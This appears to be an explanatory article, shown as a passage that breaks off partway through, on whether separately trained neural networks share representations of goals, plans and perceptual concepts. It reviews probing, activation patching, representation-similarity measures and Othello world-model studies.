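# Do neural networks converge on goals and plans as they do on perceptual concepts?

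## What is being asked, and four things called a goal representation

An artificial neural network does arithmetic in layers. Its input is a set of numbers that describe an image, a sentence or a position in a game. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces an output, such as a label, a word or a move. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody decides what the numbers passed between layers will stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out.

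Researchers often find that separately trained networks encode what they perceive in similar ways, even when they start from different random weights and sometimes when their designs differ. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak claim, that networks converge on the same algorithms, from a strong one, that the internal representations themselves converge. They judge the strong claim less well supported. Two networks that have each learned to recognise dogs may both contain something that stands for "dog". Do two networks that have each learned to reach a target both contain something that stands for the target as a goal? If they work out their moves in advance, do they store those moves in similar ways?

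Some researchers have reasoned that if neural networks share concepts, an observer could find a network's goals and even replace them. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed finding an AI system's internal concept of, say, what its user intends, finding the process by which the system searches for ways to achieve things, and making that concept the target of the search. *Natural abstractions*, a summary of the wider research programme, describes a similar aim of identifying "utility-function-like components inside an AI" and replacing them with the user's values.

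Wentworth's proposal explicitly rests on two assumptions. The first is that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds well enough for the system to have formed a usable concept of the target. The second is that training has produced a general-purpose search process whose target someone could replace. Agreement between networks about dogs and chairs supports only the first assumption. A network might have an excellent concept of what its user wants but no search process that could take that concept as its target. A commenter under Wentworth's post doubted that the systems people care about will contain such a search at all, because search takes far more computation than rules of thumb and training strongly favors efficiency.

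### Reading a network and intervening on it

An *activation* is the value of a unit inside the network for a given input. In a convolutional network, a common design for images and game boards, the units form *channels*. A channel is a grid of activations covering the input, each responding to the same pattern at its own location. For example, a channel that responds to red has high values wherever something red appears.

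A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the activations encode. Single units often respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, as Barez and colleagues recount, so researchers look for *directions*. A direction is a fixed weighting of many activations whose total rises and falls with some property. Suppose a layer has three activations and the weighting is (0.5, −1, 0.25). An input that produces the activations (2, 1, 4) gives a total of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and an input that produces (6, 1, 4) gives 3. If the total is near 1 whenever a marked square lies in column 1 of a grid, near 3 whenever it lies in column 3, and so on, then the direction encodes the column. Many features have roughly this form, but others lie along curves or spread across several directions.

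To find a direction, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they already know the property, record the activations *h*, and fit the numbers *W* and *b* in

ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*)

so that the prediction ŷ matches the known answer. (The function g only turns the total into a label or a probability.) Then they try the probe on new inputs. They keep it small, because a powerful probe could compute the property for itself out of raw material in the activations. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

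A probe's high accuracy on new inputs shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe reads activations without changing them, so it would score just as well if later layers ignored the property.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured how much a model relies on information that a probe can find in its activations. They trained probes for six linguistic properties on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. For each property, they deleted from the activations every direction that a linear probe could use to predict it, then checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at about 94%. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech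 cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while deleting an equal number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much the deletion hurt word prediction.

The drop to 12% is stronger evidence than the absence of a drop. BERT may already have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, and a network that stores the same information in two places can lose one copy without performing worse.

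A probe can predict an agent's goals accurately even if the agent doesn't represent them. In *Searching for Goals*, linear probes on the activations of an agent playing Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, predicted the agent's likely goals with high accuracy. But so did probes on the raw observation, because a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the sensible next step obvious. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how language models represent choices they haven't made yet, includes such comparisons in its definition of what researchers are looking for.

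To learn whether a network uses a feature, an experimenter has to change the activations and watch the output. *Activation patching* replaces some activations with those from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while replacing, say, the output of one layer with the saved values. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activations carry information about the landmark that the model uses. The experiment traces only what differs between the two sentences, so it will not find the parts of the model that detect that both are in English.

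The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether those activations are enough to produce the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on them. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disrupting one changes nothing, which makes it seem unimportant, but restoring one in a run where both are disrupted brings the behaviour back.

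A *steering vector* is a vector that the experimenter adds to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. One popular recipe takes the average activations over inputs that produce the behaviour, subtracts the average over inputs that do not, and adds the difference *v*, scaled by some strength α, while the network runs:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + α*v*

Contrasting requests that a chatbot refuses with requests that it grants yields a vector that makes refusals more or less frequent. Barez and colleagues count successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but they warn that the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through pathways that the network does not ordinarily use to produce that behaviour.

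### World models, goal locations, plans and preferences

With these tools researchers have reported finding "goals" inside networks, and the word has covered at least four different things.

A *world model* is an internal encoding of the state of the environment, and sometimes also of how actions change it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) covers only the state. In its example, a network receives camera images from a robot vacuum cleaner. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can map its activations to the robot's position on a floor plan. A function of the same kind must also fail on the raw input, because otherwise the position could be read directly from the images. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, the term usually means a predictor. *General agents contain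 world models* (2025) defines it as an approximation of the rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. Neither definition mentions the agent's goal, so a vacuum cleaner that seeks dirt and one that avoids it could have the same world model.

A *goal-location representation* encodes the location of whatever the agent usually heads for, such as the cheese in a maze. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They prompted the model to walk to a goal square on text maps ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. A small nonlinear probe, applied to activations at the end of the prompt, labelled the goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on map size, but it also tended to label neighbouring squares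 as the goal.

Arghal and colleagues also patched the model, replacing its activations with those from maps on which the goal or the agent was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the goal did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched all layers together, and then only at the words that spelled out the map or at the position just before the answer. They call these experiments preliminary, but the activations that reveal a goal's location to an observer may be a poor place to intervene to change where the agent goes.

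A *plan representation* is an encoding of the system's own future actions or outputs that helps to cause them. Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned about the map, the decoder got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and that best result came from activations recorded before the reasoning. The activations therefore contain some information about future moves, but patching the positions of the goal and the agent does not show whether that information helps to produce the moves.

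A *preference* is whatever makes a system choose one outcome over another across many situations. This definition doesn't specify what form a preference takes, and it allows for preferences that nobody asked for. On maps with a key but no door to unlock, GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Even an accurate probe for the goal square would not detect this preference.

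Researchers also have to distinguish preference from ability, since an agent that never reaches a square may be avoiding it or may be bad at navigating. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) offers a method for telling whether two trained agents differ in preference or in ability, and tests it on a traffic-merging task.

### An approaching agent and an avoiding agent

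An invented example shows how two agents can match on one of these things and differ on another. Take a grid of 5 by 5 squares, with (1,1) at the bottom left and (5,5) at the top right; the first number is the column, the second the row. One square carries a mark. Each agent encodes its own position and the position of the mark, and the two agents do so with exactly the same directions. Each then considers its possible moves (left, right, up, down) and works out how far from the mark each would leave it, counting distance in steps. It gives each move the score

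*s* × (distance now − distance after the move)

and takes the highest score, with ties going to the sideways move. In the approaching agent *s* is +1. In the avoiding agent *s* is −1. Nothing else differs.

Suppose the mark is at (5,4) and each agent starts at (3,3), three steps away. Moving right or up would put an agent two steps from the mark, and moving left or down would put it four steps away. The approaching agent goes right, right and up, and reaches the mark in three moves. The avoiding agent goes left, left, down and down, and ends in the corner at (1,1), seven steps from the mark.

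A probe for the marked square now scores perfectly on both agents, wherever the mark is. Any measure of how similarly they encode it would give the highest possible value. Here is how they compare on the four things:

| | Approaching agent | Avoiding agent | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Own square, marked square, effect of each move | The same | Yes |
| Goal-location representation | Its encoding of the marked square | At most an encoding of the far corner | No |
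| Plan representation | None: it picks one move at a time | None | Nothing to compare |
| Preference | Nearer the mark over farther from it | Farther from the mark over nearer to it | No: opposite |

In the goal-location row, both agents encode the marked square equally well, but this encoding counts as a goal-location representation only in an agent that heads for the mark, which is a fact about its behaviour. Probing for the far corner instead would not separate the agents either. Wherever one corner is farthest from the mark, the mark's position determines which corner it is, so a probe could find that corner in the approaching agent too. If the agents encoded their routes in advance, a probe for plans would tell them apart, because it would decode "right, right, up" from one and "left, left, down, down" from the other.

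The simplest test of the agents as they stand is to move the mark and watch where they go. One position of the mark is not enough, because an agent that always walks right would set off from (3,3) in the same direction as the approaching agent. Over many positions, the approaching agent moves toward the mark and the avoiding agent moves away from it. The avoiding agent reaches its corner in the fewest possible moves, so inability does not explain its retreat.

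Activation patching can also tell the agents apart, provided that the experimenter records which way the move changes. The experimenter runs each agent from (3,3) with the mark at (1,4), saves the encoding of the mark, and patches it into a run with the mark at (5,4). The approaching agent now goes left instead of right, and the avoiding agent goes right instead of left. Checking only whether the patch affects the move would not distinguish them, because it affects both. A steering vector, computed as the average activations with the mark in column 1 minus the average with the mark in column 5, will likewise push the approaching agent left and the avoiding agent right.

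The two agents differ in *s*, a weight that has the same value for every input, so there are no contrasting examples within either agent for training a probe to detect it. An observer could easily find the minus sign by tracing the arithmetic from the encoding of the mark to the choice of move, because it is in one place in these agents, though it may not be in a trained network.

In *Searching for Goals*, adding the probes' directions as steering vectors did not make the Craftax agent pursue other goals, but changing its weights did. The experimenters retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting somewhere between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new objective. The experimenters suspect that the transplant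 strengthened particular reflexes rather than changing the target of a general planner.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* includes the open conjecture that an agent that appears to have a goal, at least a fairly predictable one, will contain an explicit representation of it. What two networks must have in common to share a goal depends on what a goal is. One answer is that a goal is a feature, something that a network stores and that an observer with the right tools can read. The other is that a goal is a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways under certain conditions. A disposition consists in what the network would do, and it need not match any single thing inside the network.

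## How far perceptual concepts converge across models

Researchers first compared separately trained networks in detail on image recognition. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several networks and looked for units in one that behaved like units in another. Unit 12 of one network need not correspond to unit 12 of the next, so they tried pairing each unit with a single partner, predicting each unit from a few units of the other network, and sorting the units of both networks into groups. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), which borrowed the method, the networks reliably learned to detect edges in their early layers, but features closer to the meaning of the image sometimes differed.

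*Agent Embeddings* applied the method to something closer to a goal. It studied policy networks, which map a situation to probabilities over actions, whose task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The networks that balanced the pole well had more similar activations than the ones that balanced it badly, even though the good networks took different actions. For example, one network may push left, right, left, right while another pushes right, left, right, left, and both keep the pole up. The task is very simple, but the result shows that networks can have similar representations without behaving similarly.

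In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality, the idea that similar features, and similar connections between them, form across models and tasks. Their main example was the curve detector, a unit that responds to a curved line at a particular orientation. They found it in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, including several with different designs. They also repeatedly found units that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. The recurrence of these units is more striking than that of edge detectors, because nobody had thought to look for them. But these are low-level features, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal". They also warned that the activations of two units can be correlated even when the units detect different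 things. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond similarly to most photographs.

The boldest version of the idea came from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Images and sentences are both traces of the same world, so a network that models either one well enough should end up modelling what lies behind both. Huh and colleagues expect three pressures to push networks in this direction:

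- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the choice.
- Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks more so.

They also proved a version of the claim for an idealized world. In this world, events happen in sequence, and images and sentences each record every event without loss. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the dot product of its vectors for observations *a* and *b* (multiply matching entries and add up the products) equals

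log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

plus a constant. The ratio says how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. It depends only on the events, so a network that sees images and a network that reads sentences arrive at the same dot products.

Real images and sentences each lose different information. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to turn into a picture. They also note that robotics has not shown the same convergence. They limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts. This limit matters for goals because many of the agents that researchers have examined for goals learned a single game or maze.

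### Shared content, shared geometry and shared causal role

The claim that two networks have the same concept of a dog can mean at least three things, each harder to show than the last.

Two networks have *shared content* if the same property can be decoded from each of them with its own probe. For example, one probe might detect dogs from network A's activations and another from network B's, even if the networks encode dogs differently. The networks have *shared geometry* if they arrange inputs similarly, so that a simple map, such as a rotation, turns one network's representations into the other's. Both might place dogs close to wolves and far from lorries, for example. To show this, an experimenter has to run both networks on the same inputs and find one map that works for all of them. The networks have *shared causal role* if the corresponding representations affect each network's output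 in the same way. To show this, an experimenter has to intervene in both networks and compare the effects.

The approaching and avoiding agents encode the marked square with the same content and geometry, but the encoding has a different causal role in each because it leads one agent to move toward the square and the other to move away from it.

Two networks can also produce the same outputs from representations with different geometries. Suppose a network computes a representation *h* and multiplies it by weights *W* to get its output. Replace *h* with *Vh*, where *V* is any matrix that has an inverse, and replace *W* with *WV*<sup>−1</sup>. The output is unchanged, because *WV*<sup>−1</sup>*Vh* = *Wh*, but *V* can stretch some directions and squeeze others, which changes the distances between the representations of different inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*,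 tested whether training leaves such differences in place. They repeatedly trained a small linear network to compress and reconstruct its input. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs they compared at each sample size met their standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or overall similarity. With the penalty, the runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples upwards. Whether two networks share a geometry can therefore depend on a detail of training that has little to do with what they have learned.

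*Model stitching* comes closer to testing a representation's causal role. The experimenter joins the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B by training a simple connecting layer between them. If the combined network still performs well, B's later layers can use what A's first layers encode, though A's own later layers may not use it in the same way. Huh and colleagues recount that Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with one network trained to recognize objects and another trained to recognize places. The combination worked, and early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

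### Two ways to score similarity

Most of the evidence concerns geometry, and most of it rests on two measures. The first is *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. Run both networks on the same *n* inputs. Put the activations of the first in a table *X* and those of the second in a table *Y*, with one row for each input, and subtract from every column its average. The linear version of CKA is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖² / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖)

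where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In effect, CKA compares two lists: how similar each pair of inputs is according to the first network, and how similar it is according to the second. The score is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a constant makes no difference, so the two networks need not have the same number of units.

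Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA, a measure for comparing networks, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) recounts that they trained networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights and found that CKA could match up the corresponding layers, unlike the older measures they tried.

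The second measure is *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each input, find its *k* nearest neighbours in the first network and its *k* nearest neighbours in the second, and take the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average of these shares over all inputs:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*<sub>X</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

An invented example shows how the two can disagree. Three models each place six pictures along a line:

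| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Lorry | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Model C | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 21 |

With *k* = 1, only the nearest neighbour counts. Models A and B both pair dog with wolf, car with lorry, and oak with pine as nearest neighbours, so their overlap is 6/6 = 1. In model C, the wolf and the car are each other's nearest neighbours, while the other four pictures keep the neighbours they have in A. The overlap of A and C is 4/6, or about 0.67. If model C's neighbours were random, its overlap with A would be 1/5 on average, because each picture has five possible neighbours.

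CKA ranks the pairs the other way round. It gives A and B only 0.25, because the vehicles and the trees have swapped places in B, and gives A and C 0.94, because the pictures in C are in the same order and roughly the same places as in A. How similar two networks are therefore depends on which kind of similarity is meant.

### Whether similarity grows with scale

Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap for their main experiments. They compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training objective, and found that models that performed well on many visual tasks were more similar to one another than weak models were. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

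The overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. Later studies repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, a setting in which chance would give about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is far above chance, but it means that the two models share, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the apparent growth comes from model size rather than from what the models have learned. CKA tends to be above zero even for two unrelated sets of activations, and it rises with the number of activations per input. Larger models have wider layers, so they score higher by chance. They also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best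 match, and with more pairs to compare, the best score will usually be higher even if the scores are random.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives the scores to expect from chance. They took a threshold *τ* that chance exceeds about 5% of the time and rescaled the real score *s* to

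(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or to zero if *s* was below *τ*. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 thus becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation was near 0.85 both before and after. The distances to those neighbours did not match across models, even at short range. They therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other.

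*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose each object has a few of many possible attributes, and a network represents the object as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute. Two objects that share many attributes will be close together in any good network, but the exact distances will differ because each network has its own weights and directions for the attributes. Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a range of models. These break activations down into a small number of active features, which often matched better across models than the original activations did. Representations also matched better for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect if part of the mismatch is noise from too few training examples.

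You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To get a measure that is global but ignores distances, You and colleagues connected all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest possible total length, and counted how many links two models shared. This overlap also survived the correction for chance and generally grew with model size. They then reduced the credit for each shared link or neighbour according to how much the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10% disagreement removes about three fifths of the credit, the scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Some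 fall was inevitable because the rule can only remove credit, but the growth with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. On this evidence, the models agree on relations between inputs, near and far, but much less on distances.

A month later, Shi and colleagues disputed both results. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and they found that such links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap and gives little information about global structure.

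Shi and colleagues object to the correction that Gröger and colleagues use. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest in layers whose activations vary along many directions. If the experimenter takes the best match over all layers and then corrects it, the layer with the highest chance level largely sets the threshold, even when the best match lies elsewhere. The correction can therefore remove or reverse a trend in a family of models where that chance level rises faster with size than the real score does. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the real score rose faster than the chance level, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared models at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its direction in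 all four families they studied. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Shi and colleagues also found reasons to be careful about neighbour overlap. When they normalized the activations in another standard way, the growth with model size in one family reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. The test is stricter on a larger collection because there are more close candidates for each of the ten places. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays nearly constant.

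Separately trained models agree well above chance on which inputs belong together, but nobody has shown that they share exact distances between inputs. Whether their agreement grows with scale depends on the measure and the models. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand a closer match between two networks' goals than between their perceptual concepts. Researchers have since aligned the internal representations of the board in networks trained on the game Othello and compared the preferences that language models state, but those comparisons, too, concern content or behaviour more than causal role.

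### Similarity does not settle what a representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that models may organize information in similar ways but deny that this shows what the models represent. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose some state of a system occurs whenever a dog is in view, and occasionally when a horse is in view in poor light. The state could mean "dog", in which case the system is wrong about the horse, or it could mean "dog or horse in poor light", in which case the system is never wrong. The correlation between the state and its causes fits both meanings. Finding the same state in a second network, in the same situations, doesn't help decide between them, because that also fits both.

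Landau and Keren look for the answer in function. Many philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that its function depends on its history and on how the rest of the system uses it. If later processing uses the state to trigger behaviour suited to dogs, and the system succeeds when a dog is present but fails when a horse is, that is a reason to count the state's response to the horse as an error. An artificial network could acquire such functions through training rather than evolution. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the parts of a network use a representation in particular tasks.

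*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts the alignment but rejects the Platonic reading of it, for a different reason. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence in terms of the probability distribution over events in the world. Representations cannot converge to a distribution, because a distribution is not a representation. At most they could converge to a particular way of encoding it, which the Platonic hypothesis would have to specify.

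The objection about function is stronger for goals than for perceptual concepts such as dogs. An observer can often tell whether a network classifies dogs correctly without deciding what its internal states mean. But whether a representation of the marked square is a goal, a danger or a landmark depends entirely on how the rest of the network uses it.

### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

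Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, investigated whether models that take in a problem similarly also solve it similarly. They ran 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems, 200 each in school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main comparisons cover all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, and the two largest served as a check.

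For every problem, Usama and Chang recorded each layer's activations at the last word or word fragment of the input. They also trained probes to predict from these activations whether the model would answer correctly. The first layer where a probe did better than chance marked the boundary between a "pre-decision" and a "post-decision" stage. Average CKA was 0.875 before the boundary and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but differ in how they turn them into answers.

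Usama and Chang also report that models were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most of them got right (0.830). If models were converging on reality, they should be most similar where they succeed. In another experiment, a probe trained to predict one model's successes could predict another's with 66% accuracy, but deleting the directions that carried this information changed only 1.5% of answers in a first test and 5.5% in a larger one. Usama and Chang take this to mean that the models share information they do not use.

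The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is the result most relevant to goals and plans, since whatever determines a model's answer should lie in the later layers or feed into them. But high CKA before the boundary is weak evidence that the models learned the same thing. Usama and Chang found that average CKA between the same models was 0.864 with random weights, before any training, and 0.612 after training. Much of the similarity therefore comes from feeding the same text to networks of similar design. Shuffling the problems, as Gröger and colleagues did with captions, would not remove this similarity, because untrained networks also respond to the same words in related ways. Usama and Chang give only one score for untrained models, not one for each stage, so we don't know how much of the 0.875 came from training.

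The low score after the boundary could also arise because late layers prepare a choice from the model's own vocabulary of words and word fragments, which differs between model families. Two models could therefore solve a problem in the same way and still arrange their late activations differently. Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers" elsewhere in the study, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

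The result about difficulty does not hold in every subject. It is clear in science and in common misconceptions, but in everyday situations the difference is only 0.007. It reverses in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods of calculation give the right answer, so models that succeed have to work alike, while questions in the other subjects allow several approaches. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing. If it is right, convergence depends on how many ways there are to succeed, which is close to the first pressure Huh and colleagues proposed.

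The evidence for shared but unused information is the weakest. The probe predicts whether a model will succeed with 66% accuracy, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). The first deletion test was limited to five problems that all 14 models had solved, and the larger one used 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models. There is also little reason to expect the deletion to change many answers, because the deleted information may only indicate that a problem is easy, and a model can add up a sum without information about how easy it is. A better test would delete or replace several models' information about something the answer depends on, such as one of the numbers in the sum, and check whether their answers change in the same way.

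## Board states in Othello transformers

Board games allow a cleaner comparison than science questions do, because the experimenter knows the exact state of the game after every move. Much of the evidence comes from Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

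Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on Othello. A transformer, the design behind most language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one at every step. Each symbol was the name of a square, such as C5, and each sequence was a game. The input did not describe the board or the rules, or even show that C5 is next to D5.

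After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games does not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, a quarter of the possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained small nonlinear probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time. At the seventh of the eight layers, the probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network, so even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the moves. Training the network reduced the error to 1.7%.

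To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues picked one square in a position and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated the edit in several successive layers because later layers also draw on activations that the first edit doesn't change. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. The network could not have memorized the legal moves for those boards because they never appeared in training.

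### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes did much worse, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, which suggested that the network encoded the board in some complicated way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that these probes did badly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network encodes discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

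In a game that opens with black playing C5 and white playing C4, E5 holds a black disc throughout. By contrast, white's move captures the disc on D4.

| Last move | Player to move | Disc on E5 | Label for E5 | Disc on D4 | Label for D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
| White plays C4 | Black | Black | Mine | White | Yours |

Suppose each square has a direction whose total is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The total for E5 goes from −1 to +1 although its disc is unchanged, and the total for D4 stays at −1 although its disc has changed colour. Over many games, discs of either colour produce +1 about as often as −1, so no cut-off on this direction can separate black from white. The earlier nonlinear probes succeeded because a nonlinear probe can combine the total with information about whose turn it is.

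With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding a steering vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as much as the more laborious earlier method did. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

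A researcher who compared two such networks using linear probes for black discs would have wrongly concluded that neither encoded the board in a simple way. Researchers could make the same mistake with goals, where the right labels are much harder to guess.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hazineh and colleagues found linear representations of the board in Othello transformers of several sizes, even one with a single layer. This is evidence that the networks represent the same content, but not that their representations have the same geometry.

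### Seven architectures and a rotation

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, compared separately trained networks directly. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Some of these have a separate part for taking in the input and some do not, and the largest have about 7 billion parameters. Yuan and Søgaard then tested whether a simple map could carry one model's activations into another's, using a method that researchers developed for matching the vocabularies of different languages:

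1. Run both models on the same games and record the activations of the final layer after each move. The activations of the two models at the same point in the same game form a pair. Yuan and Søgaard took their pairs from 1,000 games.
2. Put the first model's activations in a table *F*<sub>1</sub> and the second's in a table *F*<sub>2</sub>, with one column for each position. Find the matrix *W* that makes ‖*WF*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub>‖ as small as possible. In the standard Procrustes method, *W* may only rotate or reflect the activations, so it cannot stretch them to force a fit.
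3. Apply *W* to the first model's activations, pick out the pairs that now match best, and fit *W* again on those. Repeat this several times.
4. On games held back for testing, measure the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's own. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

For example, suppose one model represents two positions as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Rotating the first pair 90 degrees counterclockwise gives exactly the second pair, so their similarity after the rotation is 1.

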